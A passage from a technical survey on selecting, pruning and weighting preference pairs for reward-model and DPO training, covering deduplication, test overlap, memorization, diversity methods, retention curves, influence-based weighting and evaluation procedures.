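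*Tulu 3* (2024) tested the UltraFeedback case with DPO. Forming more pairs from the same responses to 64,000 prompts raised the number of pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then 383,000. Average performance at 383,000 pairs was about the same as at 64,000, and scores on school mathematics, reading comprehension and AlpacaEval fell slightly. In a separate experiment, adding pairs with new prompts improved performance. For DPO on labels of this kind, a limit of one or two pairs per prompt therefore seems to reduce performance little, if at all. The experiment did not cover reward models or human labels.

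Prompts can also repeat between training stages. Pan and colleagues removed prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning. *Tulu 3* found that new prompts worked slightly better than reused ones, but its best mixture contained both, so reuse is not a strong reason to delete a pair.

### Overlap with test sets

A prompt that appears in both the training and test data can make a model look better than it is. Lin, Wei and colleagues trained reward models on 99,926 pairs and set aside another 24,806 for the final evaluation. They then removed 2,245 of these, or 9%, because their cleaned prompts also appeared elsewhere in the data. Only 121 of the removed pairs shared a prompt with the training set, while 904 shared one with the validation set and 1,252 with an earlier test set. Some matched more than one set.

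The 121 pairs would hardly have changed the results. Even if training on a prompt raised accuracy on its held-out pairs from 75% to 100%, overall accuracy would rise by only about 0.1 points. Overlap with the validation and test sets still matters because teams often use those sets to choose their settings. The count of 121 is a minimum, because exact matching misses paraphrases.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, cite RewardBench 2 as evidence that test prompts that resemble training prompts inflate scores. Its developers filtered out prompts similar to those in common training collections, and reward models scored much lower. But RewardBench 2 also has a harder format, so prompt similarity explains only part of the difference.

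If some prompts in the collection closely resemble test prompts, a selection rule that happens to favor them can beat a random control without finding better pairs. Removing those prompts from the whole collection before choosing either subset prevents this.

### What reward models memorize

Removing copied text does not remove every kind of repetition. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models with 1 billion parameters on different random subsets of the same collection. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five, which allowed them to calculate

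memorization = average σ(m) with the pair in training − average σ(m) without it

If the models give the labelled preference a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.60 otherwise, memorization is 0.35.

In two collections of human preferences, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (137,000), memorization was highest for pairs with strong human preferences. A stronger preference greatly raised the probability when the pair was in training but barely raised it when the pair was held out. For PRISM, this pattern is partly a result of the training loss, which used the strength ratings. The Community loss did not use them, so the pattern there is better evidence.

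This is consistent with the ten-model study, in which reward models overfitted the 10% of HH-RLHF pairs with the largest margins. Large margins may indicate reliable labels, but a reward model can still memorize those pairs.

The reward models also memorized how each collection was built. PRISM has responses from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors. In Community, the reward models memorized the preferences of people who joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models also used length as a shortcut, so they easily ranked unseen pairs in which the longer response won but had to memorize the exceptions.

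A subset can contain no copied text and still be repetitive if one language model wrote most of the chosen responses. A team can limit the share of pairs from each response model and hold out all pairs from some models or annotators as a stricter test. These findings are correlations, and five held-out models per pair give a noisy estimate. However, a smaller replication with larger models led to the same conclusions.

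### How a margin cut can remove whole topics

Suppose a collection has four topics with four pairs each, and a team wants to keep four of the 16 pairs. The margins in this example are invented.

| Topic | Margins | Kept by margin alone | Kept with one pair per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.1, 6.4, 5.9, 5.2 | 7.1, 6.4, 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Factual questions | 5.6, 4.8, 3.9, 3.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Refusals | 2.6, 2.2, 1.1, −0.7 | None | 2.6 |
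| Poetry | 2.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 | None | 2.0 |

Ranking by margin alone removes every refusal and every poem. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would have to score refusals and poems by what it learned from code and facts. A quota of one pair per topic keeps all four topics, but it lowers the average margin from 6.3 to 4.3 and includes less certain labels.

A team should not keep bad pairs just to fill a quota. If the quota for refusals were four, the fourth pair would have a negative margin, and it would be safer to leave that place empty.

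### Embedding the prompt or the difference

Few preference datasets have reliable topic labels, so selection for variety usually starts with embeddings. A team can embed the prompts to select a subset that covers different requests, or subtract each rejected response's embedding from the chosen response's to cover different ways that chosen and rejected responses differ.

Pairs with different prompts can still teach much the same contrast. For example, one prompt might ask for malware and another for someone's home address, but in both pairs the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. Two pairs can also share a prompt, and so have identical prompt embeddings, even if one is about accuracy and the other about tone.

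The difference between the two responses' embeddings is closer to what a reward model learns, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference in their rewards. Lin, Wei and colleagues compute the embedding difference by averaging a model's final-layer outputs over the words of each response, subtracting one average from the other and compressing the result to 64 numbers. They use it to soften labels, not to prune pairs. Little direct evidence shows which embedding works better for pruning.

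### Clusters, farthest points and determinants

Clustering with quotas extends the topic example to unlabelled data:

1. Embed every pair.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means, which places each one in the cluster with the nearest average.
3. Give each cluster a quota equal to its size times the retention ratio.
4. Fill each quota with the highest-scoring pairs in that cluster.

Rounding matters when clusters are small. If every cluster has five pairs and the retention ratio is 10%, rounding each quota up to one keeps 20% of the collection, while rounding down keeps nothing.

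Farthest-point selection spreads out the selected pairs without quotas. It starts with one pair and repeatedly adds the pair whose nearest selected neighbor is farthest away. Suppose five pairs have embeddings on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and selection starts with the pair at 2. It adds the pair at 10 first, then the one at 5, then the one at 0. Adding the most isolated pair first is a weakness because isolated texts are often garbled or in the wrong format.

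Running farthest-point selection inside each cluster limits this problem. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a small sample this way, starting from the example nearest the cluster's center. Its final selection scores each example by the sum of how much the model learns from it, its quality, and 1 minus its greatest similarity to anything already selected. On one of two datasets, this beat random selection by 7 to 9% of full-data performance. Despite its name, the method selects data for instruction tuning of vision-language models, not preference pairs.

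A determinantal point process combines quality and variety in one formula. It gives each possible subset a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix whose entry for pairs i and j is qᵢ qⱼ sᵢⱼ. Here q is a quality score, such as a rescaled margin, and s is the cosine similarity. For a subset of two pairs, the determinant is

q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

If every pair has a quality of 1, two near copies with a similarity of 0.95 have a joint score of 0.10, while two pairs with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.96. Halving the quality of one of the dissimilar pairs lowers their score to 0.24, so that pair is still a better choice than a near copy. Direct tests of this method on preference pairs are hard to find, but a closely related method has had some success in reward modeling.

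### The Fisher information of a pair

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies it to the last layer of a reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. The margin m is then a weighted sum of the entries of δ, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one.

The gradient of the loss is −σ(−m) δ, and differentiating once more gives

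Fisher information of a pair = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) × δδᵀ

The first factor is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.018 at a margin of 4 or −4, so it is largest for small margins. The second factor, the outer product of δ with itself, is a matrix that shows which features differ and by how much. Doubling δ quadruples every entry in this matrix.

The two factors, a large difference between responses and a small margin, partly conflict because a larger difference usually brings a larger margin. With a single feature of weight 1, the difference δ equals the margin m, and the information is m²σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). This is 0 at a margin of 0, rises to 0.20 at 1, peaks at 0.44 near 2.4 and falls to 0.28 at 4. With many features, responses can differ a lot and still have a small margin if the differences cancel out, for instance when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. These pairs are the most informative,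 because they show how to weigh one quality against another.

D-optimal design scores a whole subset by adding up the matrices and taking the determinant of the sum. Suppose there are two features and every margin is near zero. Pair A has a feature difference of (2, 0), pair B of (2, 0.1) and pair C of (0, 1). The determinant is 0.0025 for A and B but 0.25 for A and C, even though C's difference is smaller than B's, because the responses in C differ on a feature where those in A are the same.

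This is close to a determinantal point process in which a pair's quality is the length of δ times the square root of σ(m)(1 − σ(m)).

Finding the subset with the highest determinant is impractical, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They calculate how quickly the determinant would change if each pair's weight changed slightly, starting with every candidate included. With M for the summed matrix of all the candidates, this ranks the pairs by

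σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) × δᵀM⁻¹δ

The last part of the formula is large when few candidates differ in the same way. But the formula scores every pair separately, so two copies of an unusual pair get the same high score and selection can keep both. Duplicates therefore need to be removed first, even when the method is designed for variety.

Fisher information doesn't depend on the label, so it can't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones in a labelled collection. It does, however, give a low weight to pairs with strongly negative margins.

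### Active reward modeling with D-optimal design

Shen and colleagues tested the method by choosing which pairs to label. They used prompts from HH-RLHF and ten responses per prompt from each of three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons, added the labels and retrained the reward model. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

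One study compared eight selection methods, including choosing the pairs nearest to a tie, the pairs with the largest predicted margins, and the set of pairs with the most varied differences, regardless of margin. The tests measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each new prompt and how good its top choice was.

D-optimal design and a version of it that accounts for earlier rounds gave the best and most stable results on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better. Comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another usually made labelling more efficient, most of all for the near-tie method, but standard datasets do not contain such comparisons.

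These experiments used reward models rather than DPO, and they were simpler than practical training in two ways. The labels came from published reward models, so there was no human disagreement. The trained reward model was a small network on fixed embeddings, which suits a selection method that treats features as fixed. In a fully trained reward model, the features change during training, so a selection based on the initial features may become outdated.

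### Uncertainty and varied prompts with human labels

The most direct evidence for variety comes from Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, because people had labelled the pairs. They trained several small reward models on the outputs of a fixed language model and measured how much the reward models disagreed:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

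Unlike entropy alone, disagreement between models separates a model's ignorance from a real tie. If two models both give a response a 50% chance of winning, their disagreement is zero. If one gives it 5% and the other 95%, the average is also 50%, but the disagreement is 0.71 bits.

On TL;DR, choosing the pairs with the most disagreement was no better than choosing at random. The training set has 92,858 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and the method kept choosing pairs with the same prompts, so only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

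Melo and colleagues then added a second score, which favors prompts from sparse regions of the embedding space that the training set does not yet cover. Nearly every batch now consisted entirely of distinct prompts. The reward models needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to reach the same performance on TL;DR, and 68% fewer to reach it on news summaries, which they had not trained on. With fixed language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction on TL;DR was still 31% to 33%.

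The larger gain on news articles suggests that variety matters most when the test data differ from the training data, but the news set has only 2,284 pairs. The method may also help less on collections with one pair per prompt, which have no repeated prompts to avoid. It chooses pairs before they are labelled, so the result does not directly show how to prune a labelled collection.

### DiverseEvol and ZIP

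Qi and colleagues pruned labelled collections for variety, using two methods from instruction tuning as baselines. DiverseEvol embeds the data with the current model, adds the examples farthest from those already selected, and repeats. ZIP uses no language model. It builds a subset that a compression program cannot shrink much, which means the subset has few repeated phrases.

Each method kept 10% of the pairs. The table gives RewardBench scores for reward models and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO, both in percent.

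| Training and collection | Random | DiverseEvol | ZIP | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, SHP | 68.8 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Reward model, Skywork | 71.9 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 78.1 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 70.2 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 73.9 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| DPO, SHP | 16.6 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| DPO, Skywork | 19.6 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 18.1 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 17.5 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
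| DPO, RLHFlow | 18.6 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 18.7 |

For reward models, both methods beat random selection on all four collections, by 0.4 to 2.7 points, though some of these gains are within sampling error. On RLHFlow, ZIP also beat Qi and colleagues' own method by almost a point.

Selecting for variety didn't help DPO. DiverseEvol did worse than random selection on three of the four collections, and ZIP did worse on two, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. The tests may explain part of this contrast, because a broad training set helps more on RewardBench, which has separate safety and reasoning prompts, than on AlpacaEval 2.

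Selecting varied pairs also didn't make up for using less data. On the reasoning prompts in RewardBench, the reward model trained on the full Skywork set scored 83.5%. Models trained on a tenth of it scored 63% to 64%, whether the pairs were selected randomly, with DiverseEvol or with ZIP.

### Coverage and difficulty in instruction tuning

The most detailed comparison of variety with difficulty concerns instruction tuning. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets. Choosing the hardest examples, by five measures of difficulty, was often no better than random selection.

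They suspected that the hardest examples came from too small a part of the data. To test this, they clustered the embeddings and measured how far the mix of clusters in each subset differed from the mix in the full dataset. Accuracy was higher when this difference was smaller, with rank correlations between the two of −0.71 to −0.90. But the correlations pool subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets resemble the full data more closely and also provide more training, so the correlations overstate the effect of coverage.

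The paper's own selection method is a better test. It selects k examples by forming k clusters and picking one at random from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, it did about as well as random selection, which already covers a uniform dataset well.

The advantage was clearer on 50,000 examples from the more varied Tulu 3 instruction data, though not on every test. With 5% of the examples, the model scored 62.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2% for random selection and 62.2% for the full set. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 31.8%, below the 36.5% for random selection. With 25% of the examples, it scored 40.2% on HumanEval, above the 37.5% for random selection but below the 45.9% for the full set.

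Pandia and colleagues also tried picking the hardest example in each cluster instead of a random one. This did not help, and it reduced accuracy in the smallest subsets. The result may not carry over to preference pairs, because a margin gives some evidence of whether the label is correct, while the difficulty of an example answer does not. There is still good reason to drop the pairs with negative margins from each cluster before choosing among the rest, at random or by score.

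## How much to keep, and how over-pruning shows

A retention curve shows how test results change with the share of pairs kept. As that share falls, the curve stays level or rises while pruning removes only useless pairs, then drops once pruning starts removing useful ones. Published curves drop at very different shares, and an average score can hold steady while the model loses one skill almost completely.

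### Four retention curves

| Study | Training | Collection | Amounts compared | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reward models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, then reinforcement learning | HH-RLHF, about 120,000 pairs | 40% to 100% | 40%, 50% or 60%, depending on the model |
| Qi and colleagues | Reward model with 2 billion parameters | SHP, 385,000 pairs | 5% to 100% | 15%, but nearly level from 10% upwards |
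| Huang and colleagues | SimPO on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model | UltraFeedback prompts, some rewritten | Up to 30,000 selected pairs and about 60,000 unselected ones | 30,000 selected pairs |
| Deng and colleagues | DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model | On-policy responses to UltraFeedback prompts, about 60,000 pairs | Several subset sizes and the full set | 3,000 pairs match the full set |

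On HH-RLHF, language models generally improved as Lin and colleagues cut the reward model's training data from 100% to about 60%. Two of the three then got worse before the share reached 40%. The researchers suggest that the pairs with the largest margins all express similar, simple preferences. The smallest model did best at 40%, the lowest share they tried, so its best share could be lower. This fits the DPO result of Gao and colleagues, in which the best share rose from 64% to 81% as model size increased, but Lin's three models also differ in many ways besides size.

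Qi and colleagues report their whole curve by category. The figures are RewardBench scores in percent.

| Share of SHP kept | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.7 | 58.7 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 80.7 | 63.4 | 80.6 | 55.3 | 70.6 |
| 15% | 81.0 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.0 | 71.1 |
| 20% | 81.0 | 63.7 | 80.3 | 55.8 | 70.8 |
| 30% | 80.7 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 56.1 | 69.8 |
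| 50% | 81.4 | 61.8 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| 100% | 82.0 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 56.2 | 70.1 |

The total clearly drops, by almost 8 points, when the share of pairs kept is cut from 10% to 5%. The reported optimum is 10% to 15%, but the totals from 10% upwards span only 1.3 points, which is too little to identify a best share.

Too little data doesn't obviously explain that fall, because 5% of SHP is still 19,250 pairs, and the same researchers trained a reward model that scored 73.3% on only 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback. Their rule keeps the lowest signed margins first, so the lowest 5% contains the pairs that most strongly contradict the scorer, and probably the highest concentration of wrong labels. Training on a random 5% would have shown whether the fall came from the number of pairs or from which pairs were chosen, but for SHP they report a random control only at 10%.

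Huang and colleagues started from 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had language models write new prompts based on them, and selected the best 30,000 pairs from the combined pool. Training on these pairs beat training on 60,000 pairs from all the UltraFeedback prompts, by 2.3 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.4 points on Arena-Hard. Some of that gain may come from the new prompts, so their earlier comparison of a selected 40% with a random 40% is better evidence for pruning.

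Deng and colleagues matched the full set's performance with a twentieth of the pairs only after lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01. A lower β lets the model keep learning from pairs it already ranks correctly, so a retention curve for DPO holds only for the β used. The reward-model loss has no β, so this result is no reason to expect 3,000 pairs to be enough for a reward model.

The base model matters too. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, from another experiment by Deng and colleagues.

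| Model | Before DPO | Full set | 6,000 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.1 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.3 | 39.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The selected pairs improved all three models by 9 to 15 points. The full set's effect varied more; it barely helped Mistral but raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 13 points. For that Qwen model, selection added little beyond the full set when length was controlled, though the raw win rate still rose by 2.9 points. Larger models may be less easily harmed by bad or difficult pairs, although one large model is weak evidence.

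These curves do not support a universal retention ratio. A tenth of SHP contains more than six times as many pairs as a tenth of UltraFeedback. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, the number of pairs fell by 99% with no clear change in the win rate. A team that borrows a ratio from a paper should at least check how many pairs it leaves and what kind they are.

### Losses that an average hides

Qi and colleagues selected a tenth of the pairs in the Skywork 80K set, and a reward model trained on them scored only 2.2 points lower than one trained on the full set. Scores in the RewardBench categories changed much more.

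| Category | Full set | Random 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Hard chat | 68.9 | 64.3 | 77.9 |
| Safety | 80.1 | 77.8 | 84.5 |
| Reasoning | 83.5 | 63.4 | 61.4 |
| Total | 78.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 |

The selected subset beat the full set by 2.0, 9.0 and 4.3 points in the first three categories but lost 22.1 points in reasoning. In an unweighted average of the four categories, the gains offset about two thirds of the loss. A team building a chat assistant might welcome this trade, but the reward model would be close to useless for a team training a model on mathematics and code, since guessing scores 50%.

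The random control helps to explain such losses. The gap between the full set and the random tenth measures the effect of having fewer pairs, and the gap between the random tenth and the selected tenth measures the effect of the selection rule. These are the reasoning scores for all four collections:

| Collection | Full set | Random 10% | Selected 10% | Loss from fewer pairs | Further loss from the selection rule |
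|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Skywork | 83.5 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 20.1 | 2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| RLHFlow | 77.2 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

The selected tenth scored below the full set on every collection, but for different reasons. On Skywork, nearly all of the loss came from having fewer pairs. Its developers had deliberately favored mathematics and code, and 7,700 pairs may be too few to teach those skills. On RLHFlow, a random tenth preserved most of the reasoning score, and the selection rule caused most of the loss, perhaps because it skipped mathematics pairs that the scorer already ranked confidently. Counting the mathematics and code pairs in the subset would test this. On SHP, which consists of Reddit comments, even the full set taught little reasoning, so pruning could not lower the score much.

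High scores in some categories may also reflect shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model's scores correlated strongly with response length, and to a lesser extent with tone and sycophancy. Such a model can do well in domains where the better response happens to be longer and badly elsewhere. If pruning strengthens a shortcut, it can raise scores in some categories while lowering them in others.

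Pruning can improve results in one category without worsening them in another. When Lin and colleagues pruned HH-RLHF, they kept the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs fixed. In the best run for each of the three models, both the helpfulness and harmlessness win rates were higher than with the full set. A quota for each category cannot replace the missing pairs, but it stops the ranking from removing most of them from one category.

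### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues offer a theory of when a reward model trained on one set of comparisons will rank another set correctly. It starts from the fact that if the true margin between two responses is 3 and the model's error in that margin is less than 3, the model still ranks them correctly. Accuracy therefore depends on the sizes of the true margins in the test set and of the model's errors.

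The errors depend on what the paper calls connectivity. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A to D, and the training set compares only A with B and C with D. Adding 10 points to the scores of both C and D changes neither training margin, so the loss stays the same, but it can reverse the order of A and C in a test. A single comparison of B with C would link the two pairs, and the same shift would then change the loss.

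The definition generalizes the example to any class of reward functions. It searches for the two functions f and g that are hardest to tell apart in training but differ most in the test:

connectivity = smallest possible value of [average squared difference between the margins of f and g on the training comparisons] / [variance of f − g over the test responses]

In the unlinked example this is zero. For any threshold k above zero, the theory then gives a lower bound on accuracy:

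accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k − D × C / (k² × connectivity)

D is a constant, and C grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with more training pairs. Since k is squared, doubling the test margins can make up for a fourfold fall in connectivity, if nothing else changes.

The margins in this bound are those of the test pairs. Keeping only training pairs with large margins does not enlarge the test margins unless it also changes the reward that the model learns, as parameter inflation can. Pruning reduces the number of training pairs. It can also reduce connectivity, for instance if B and C in the example are nearly tied and the margin rule drops the only comparison that links the groups. The theory therefore describes the drawbacks of pruning better than its benefits, and it leaves out wrong labels, which are the main reason to prune by margin.

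To test the theory on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear scoring layer on the fixed embeddings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 10,000 pairs from each of four collections. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from a Skywork reward model. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training collection | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
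|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

Neither margin size nor connectivity alone explains the ranking. SHP had the smallest margins and the highest connectivity, and it came second to UltraFeedback, which had larger margins. The two safety-focused collections had large margins, low connectivity and the lowest accuracy. The theory predicts this pattern, but four collections are too few to rule out other explanations. The collections also differ in how people or models labelled them, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test prompts.

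In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, connectivity was low when the rejected responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Deliberately increasing connectivity helped only when the true margins were already large.

Before training, a team can compute connectivity for the pruned subset and for a random subset of the same size. If the pruned subset's connectivity is much lower for the intended test prompts, the selection rule has probably removed comparisons that matter. The researchers compared whole collections, not pruned versions of one, so this use of the measure still needs testing.

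### Selecting for a stated target

Connectivity measures whether the training comparisons cover the target. Influence scores instead estimate how much each pair helps on it. The quantity of interest is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in validation performance when a team trains with a pair and then without it. Measuring this directly would take one training run per pair, so influence functions estimate it from gradients. In the simplest form,

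influence of a pair ≈ gradient of the pair's loss · gradient of the validation loss

The dot product is positive if a training step on the pair would also lower the validation loss, and negative if it would raise it. Zhang and colleagues note that for DPO, the dot product depends on the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses, and on how well that difference agrees with the same difference on the validation pairs.

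Mathematics pairs in the collection tend to get high influence scores when the validation set contains mathematics pairs, while a validation set of refusals favors other pairs. But a small validation set is an imperfect guide, so the pairs with the highest influence may only suit its quirks. This could be why the middle third of pairs by influence gave better DPO results than the top third in experiments.

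For reward models, the most detailed work is by Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They learn a weight for every pair instead of deciding which pairs to keep. The training loss becomes the sum of each pair's usual loss multiplied by its weight, and a small, trusted target set determines the weights:

1. Give every pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model for part of a run.
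2. Measure its loss on the target set.
3. Calculate the metagradient, which shows how that loss would have changed if each weight had been slightly different. This requires differentiating through the training steps themselves.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that helped and lower those of pairs that hurt, but never below zero.
5. Continue training with the new weights, and start again from the original model after each complete run.

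Influence scores and single-step methods consider only a pair's immediate effect. Driss and colleagues usually differentiated through 5% to 10% of a training run, and their results were much worse when they cut this to around one step.

The main comparison used a reward model with half a billion parameters, trained on 155,577 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The target was science, mathematics and code, with 6,796 pairs for learning the weights and another 6,796 for the final test. Three influence-based methods used the same target set to rank the training pairs. The table gives test losses, so lower is better.

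| Method | 10% of pairs kept | 90% of pairs kept | All pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.74 | 0.64 | – |
| Influence functions | 1.76 | 0.63 | – |
| TRAK | 1.02 | 0.62 | – |
| Learned weights | – | – | 0.58 |

A model that gives every pair a margin of zero has a loss of 0.69. The models trained on 10% of the pairs had a far higher loss, so they must have been confidently wrong about many pairs. One possible reason is that every run had the same number of training steps, so each kept pair appeared ten times.

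The choice of pairs may have made this worse. The chosen response was the shorter one in 40% of pairs in the full collection, but in 81% of the tenth selected by TracIn, so a reward model could learn to prefer short answers. (The main text says the skew favors longer responses, but the figures in the appendix show the opposite.) The share was 57% for influence functions and 45% for TRAK, which had the smallest loss of the three. The skew shows that a score tied to a target can still produce a badly distorted subset, though Driss and colleagues caution that it does not prove that length caused the losses.

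### Whether weighting beats dropping

Dropping pairs is a special case of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1, so weighting should do at least as well if the method finds good weights. It can also give a partly relevant pair an intermediate weight and reduce a topic's influence without removing the topic entirely.

The evidence from Driss and colleagues favors weighting over selection. Learned weights gave the lowest test loss on all four training collections, 0.025 to 0.041 below the best selection method. On the largest collection, the loss was 15% lower than with equal weights. But each result for a selected subset came from one run. The selection methods were also all based on influence, so the experiment does not show that weighting beats selection by margin or difficulty.

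Weighting was especially useful for mixed data. With 45,000 human labels and 110,000 labels from the language model Gemini 3 Flash, a reward model trained without weights did no better than one trained on the human labels alone. Training on the mixture with learned weights gave the best result. In another test, the researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers. The weights of those votes fell as they were learned, which undid the damage in almost all cases.

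Simpler kinds of weighting have worked less well. The loss variants Liu and colleagues tried did not beat the ordinary loss, perhaps because they contain no information about the target.

Unlike dropping pairs, learning weights doesn't save compute, because the model still trains on every pair and the method needs several complete runs. On two smaller collections, weighting needed 49 and 58 GPU-hours to match or beat the selection methods' trade-off between compute and loss. Driss and colleagues reduced the compute by learning the weights once, on the half-billion-parameter model, and reusing them for larger models with up to 7 billion parameters, all of which improved. They also trained a small linear rule that calculates a weight from the embeddings of the prompt and both responses, so it can be applied to pairs outside its training data.

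Weighting can also discard more information than it seems to. A common measure of the effective number of pairs is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 10 pairs in 100 have a weight of 5 and the others 0.5, the effective number is about 33. Training on all 100 weighted pairs then involves roughly as much random error as training on 33 equally weighted pairs.

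Another risk is overfitting the target. When the target was a set of 3,000 difficult Arena prompts, the first few weight updates lowered the test loss on one collection, but later updates raised it again. Deciding when to stop requires a separate validation set.

A team with trusted pairs from the target domain can train on them or use them to learn the weights. Driss and colleagues compared the options with several budgets of science, mathematics and code pairs. The best split was always to use 250 pairs to learn the weights and add the rest to the training data. This beat training on every pair, so even a small target set can be worth holding back.

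The paper's theoretical results cover linear regression with weights of 0 or 1, where each example is either kept or dropped. They show that a few target examples can identify a clean subset of a large, flawed collection even when they are too few to learn from directly. This supports selecting data for a target, but does not show whether fractional weights are better.

### A test procedure for a pruned set

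The published experiments suggest a procedure for testing a selection rule on a reward model:

1. Remove duplicates, then set aside a validation set and a test set that share no prompts with the training pairs.
2. Train at several retention ratios, such as 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 100%.
3. At each ratio, train on a random control as well.
4. Give every run the same number of training steps.
5. Repeat each run with at least three seeds, and draw a new random control each time.
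6. Report every category separately.
7. Test on a domain that played no part in selection or training.
8. Use the reward model to choose or train responses, and judge the results.

Step 4 prevents the common mistake of confusing the effect of pruning with the effect of training length. With 128 pairs in a batch, one pass over 60,000 pairs takes 469 steps, but one pass over 6,000 takes only 47. A model trained on the smaller set could do worse because it is undertrained, or better because it had less time to overfit. Driss and colleagues repeat the kept pairs until every run has the same length, and use 100 separate pairs to choose a checkpoint from each run. Repeating pairs risks memorization, but the random control has the same risk. A team that wants to save compute should also compare single passes, since that is how it will train in practice.

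For step 7, a new domain should differ in what people want as well as in topic. The *RMGAP* benchmark (2026) is built for this. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response has three differently worded prompts that call for its style. A reward model that always prefers one style will fail most of the time, even if it does well on chat, writing, reasoning and safety prompts that have a single standard answer.

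Step 8 is necessary because a reward model has to score responses unlike those it trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on responses from the language model optimized against it. Optimization tends to find styles, lengths and loopholes that were rare in the training pairs, so a test set of ordinary pairs cannot reveal the gap. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on selected and random subsets had about the same test accuracy, but the best selected subset led to a language model with a win rate 6 to 9 points higher than the best random subset did.

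Best-of-N sampling is the version of this step that takes the least compute. The language model writes N responses to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and an independent judge compares it with a randomly chosen response. The judge should not be the model that computed the margins, because the test would then favor agreement with the selection rule. Raising N from 4 to 16 and then 64 selects more strongly for high reward-model scores. If those scores keep rising while the judge's ratings fall, the reward model is unreliable on the responses it scores highest. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the scores even more strongly, but it takes much longer and adds its own variation between runs.

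The pattern of results helps to locate the problem:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Selected and random subsets both fall well below the full set | Too few pairs |
| Only the selected subset falls | The rule drops useful pairs or keeps mislabelled ones |
| The total holds, but one category falls | The subset has lost coverage of that category |
| Familiar domains hold, but the new domain gets worse | The remaining comparisons are too narrow |
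| Accuracy holds, but best-of-N results get worse | The reward model extrapolates badly to the language model's own responses |

### Sampling error and paired tests

Many reported gains are small enough to be due to the choice of test prompts. If a reward model ranks a share p of n test pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,985), or about 0.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the errors are independent, so a difference smaller than about 2.2 points could plausibly be due to chance. Category scores are noisier, and a category with a quarter of the prompts has twice the standard error, about 1.6 points for a single score.

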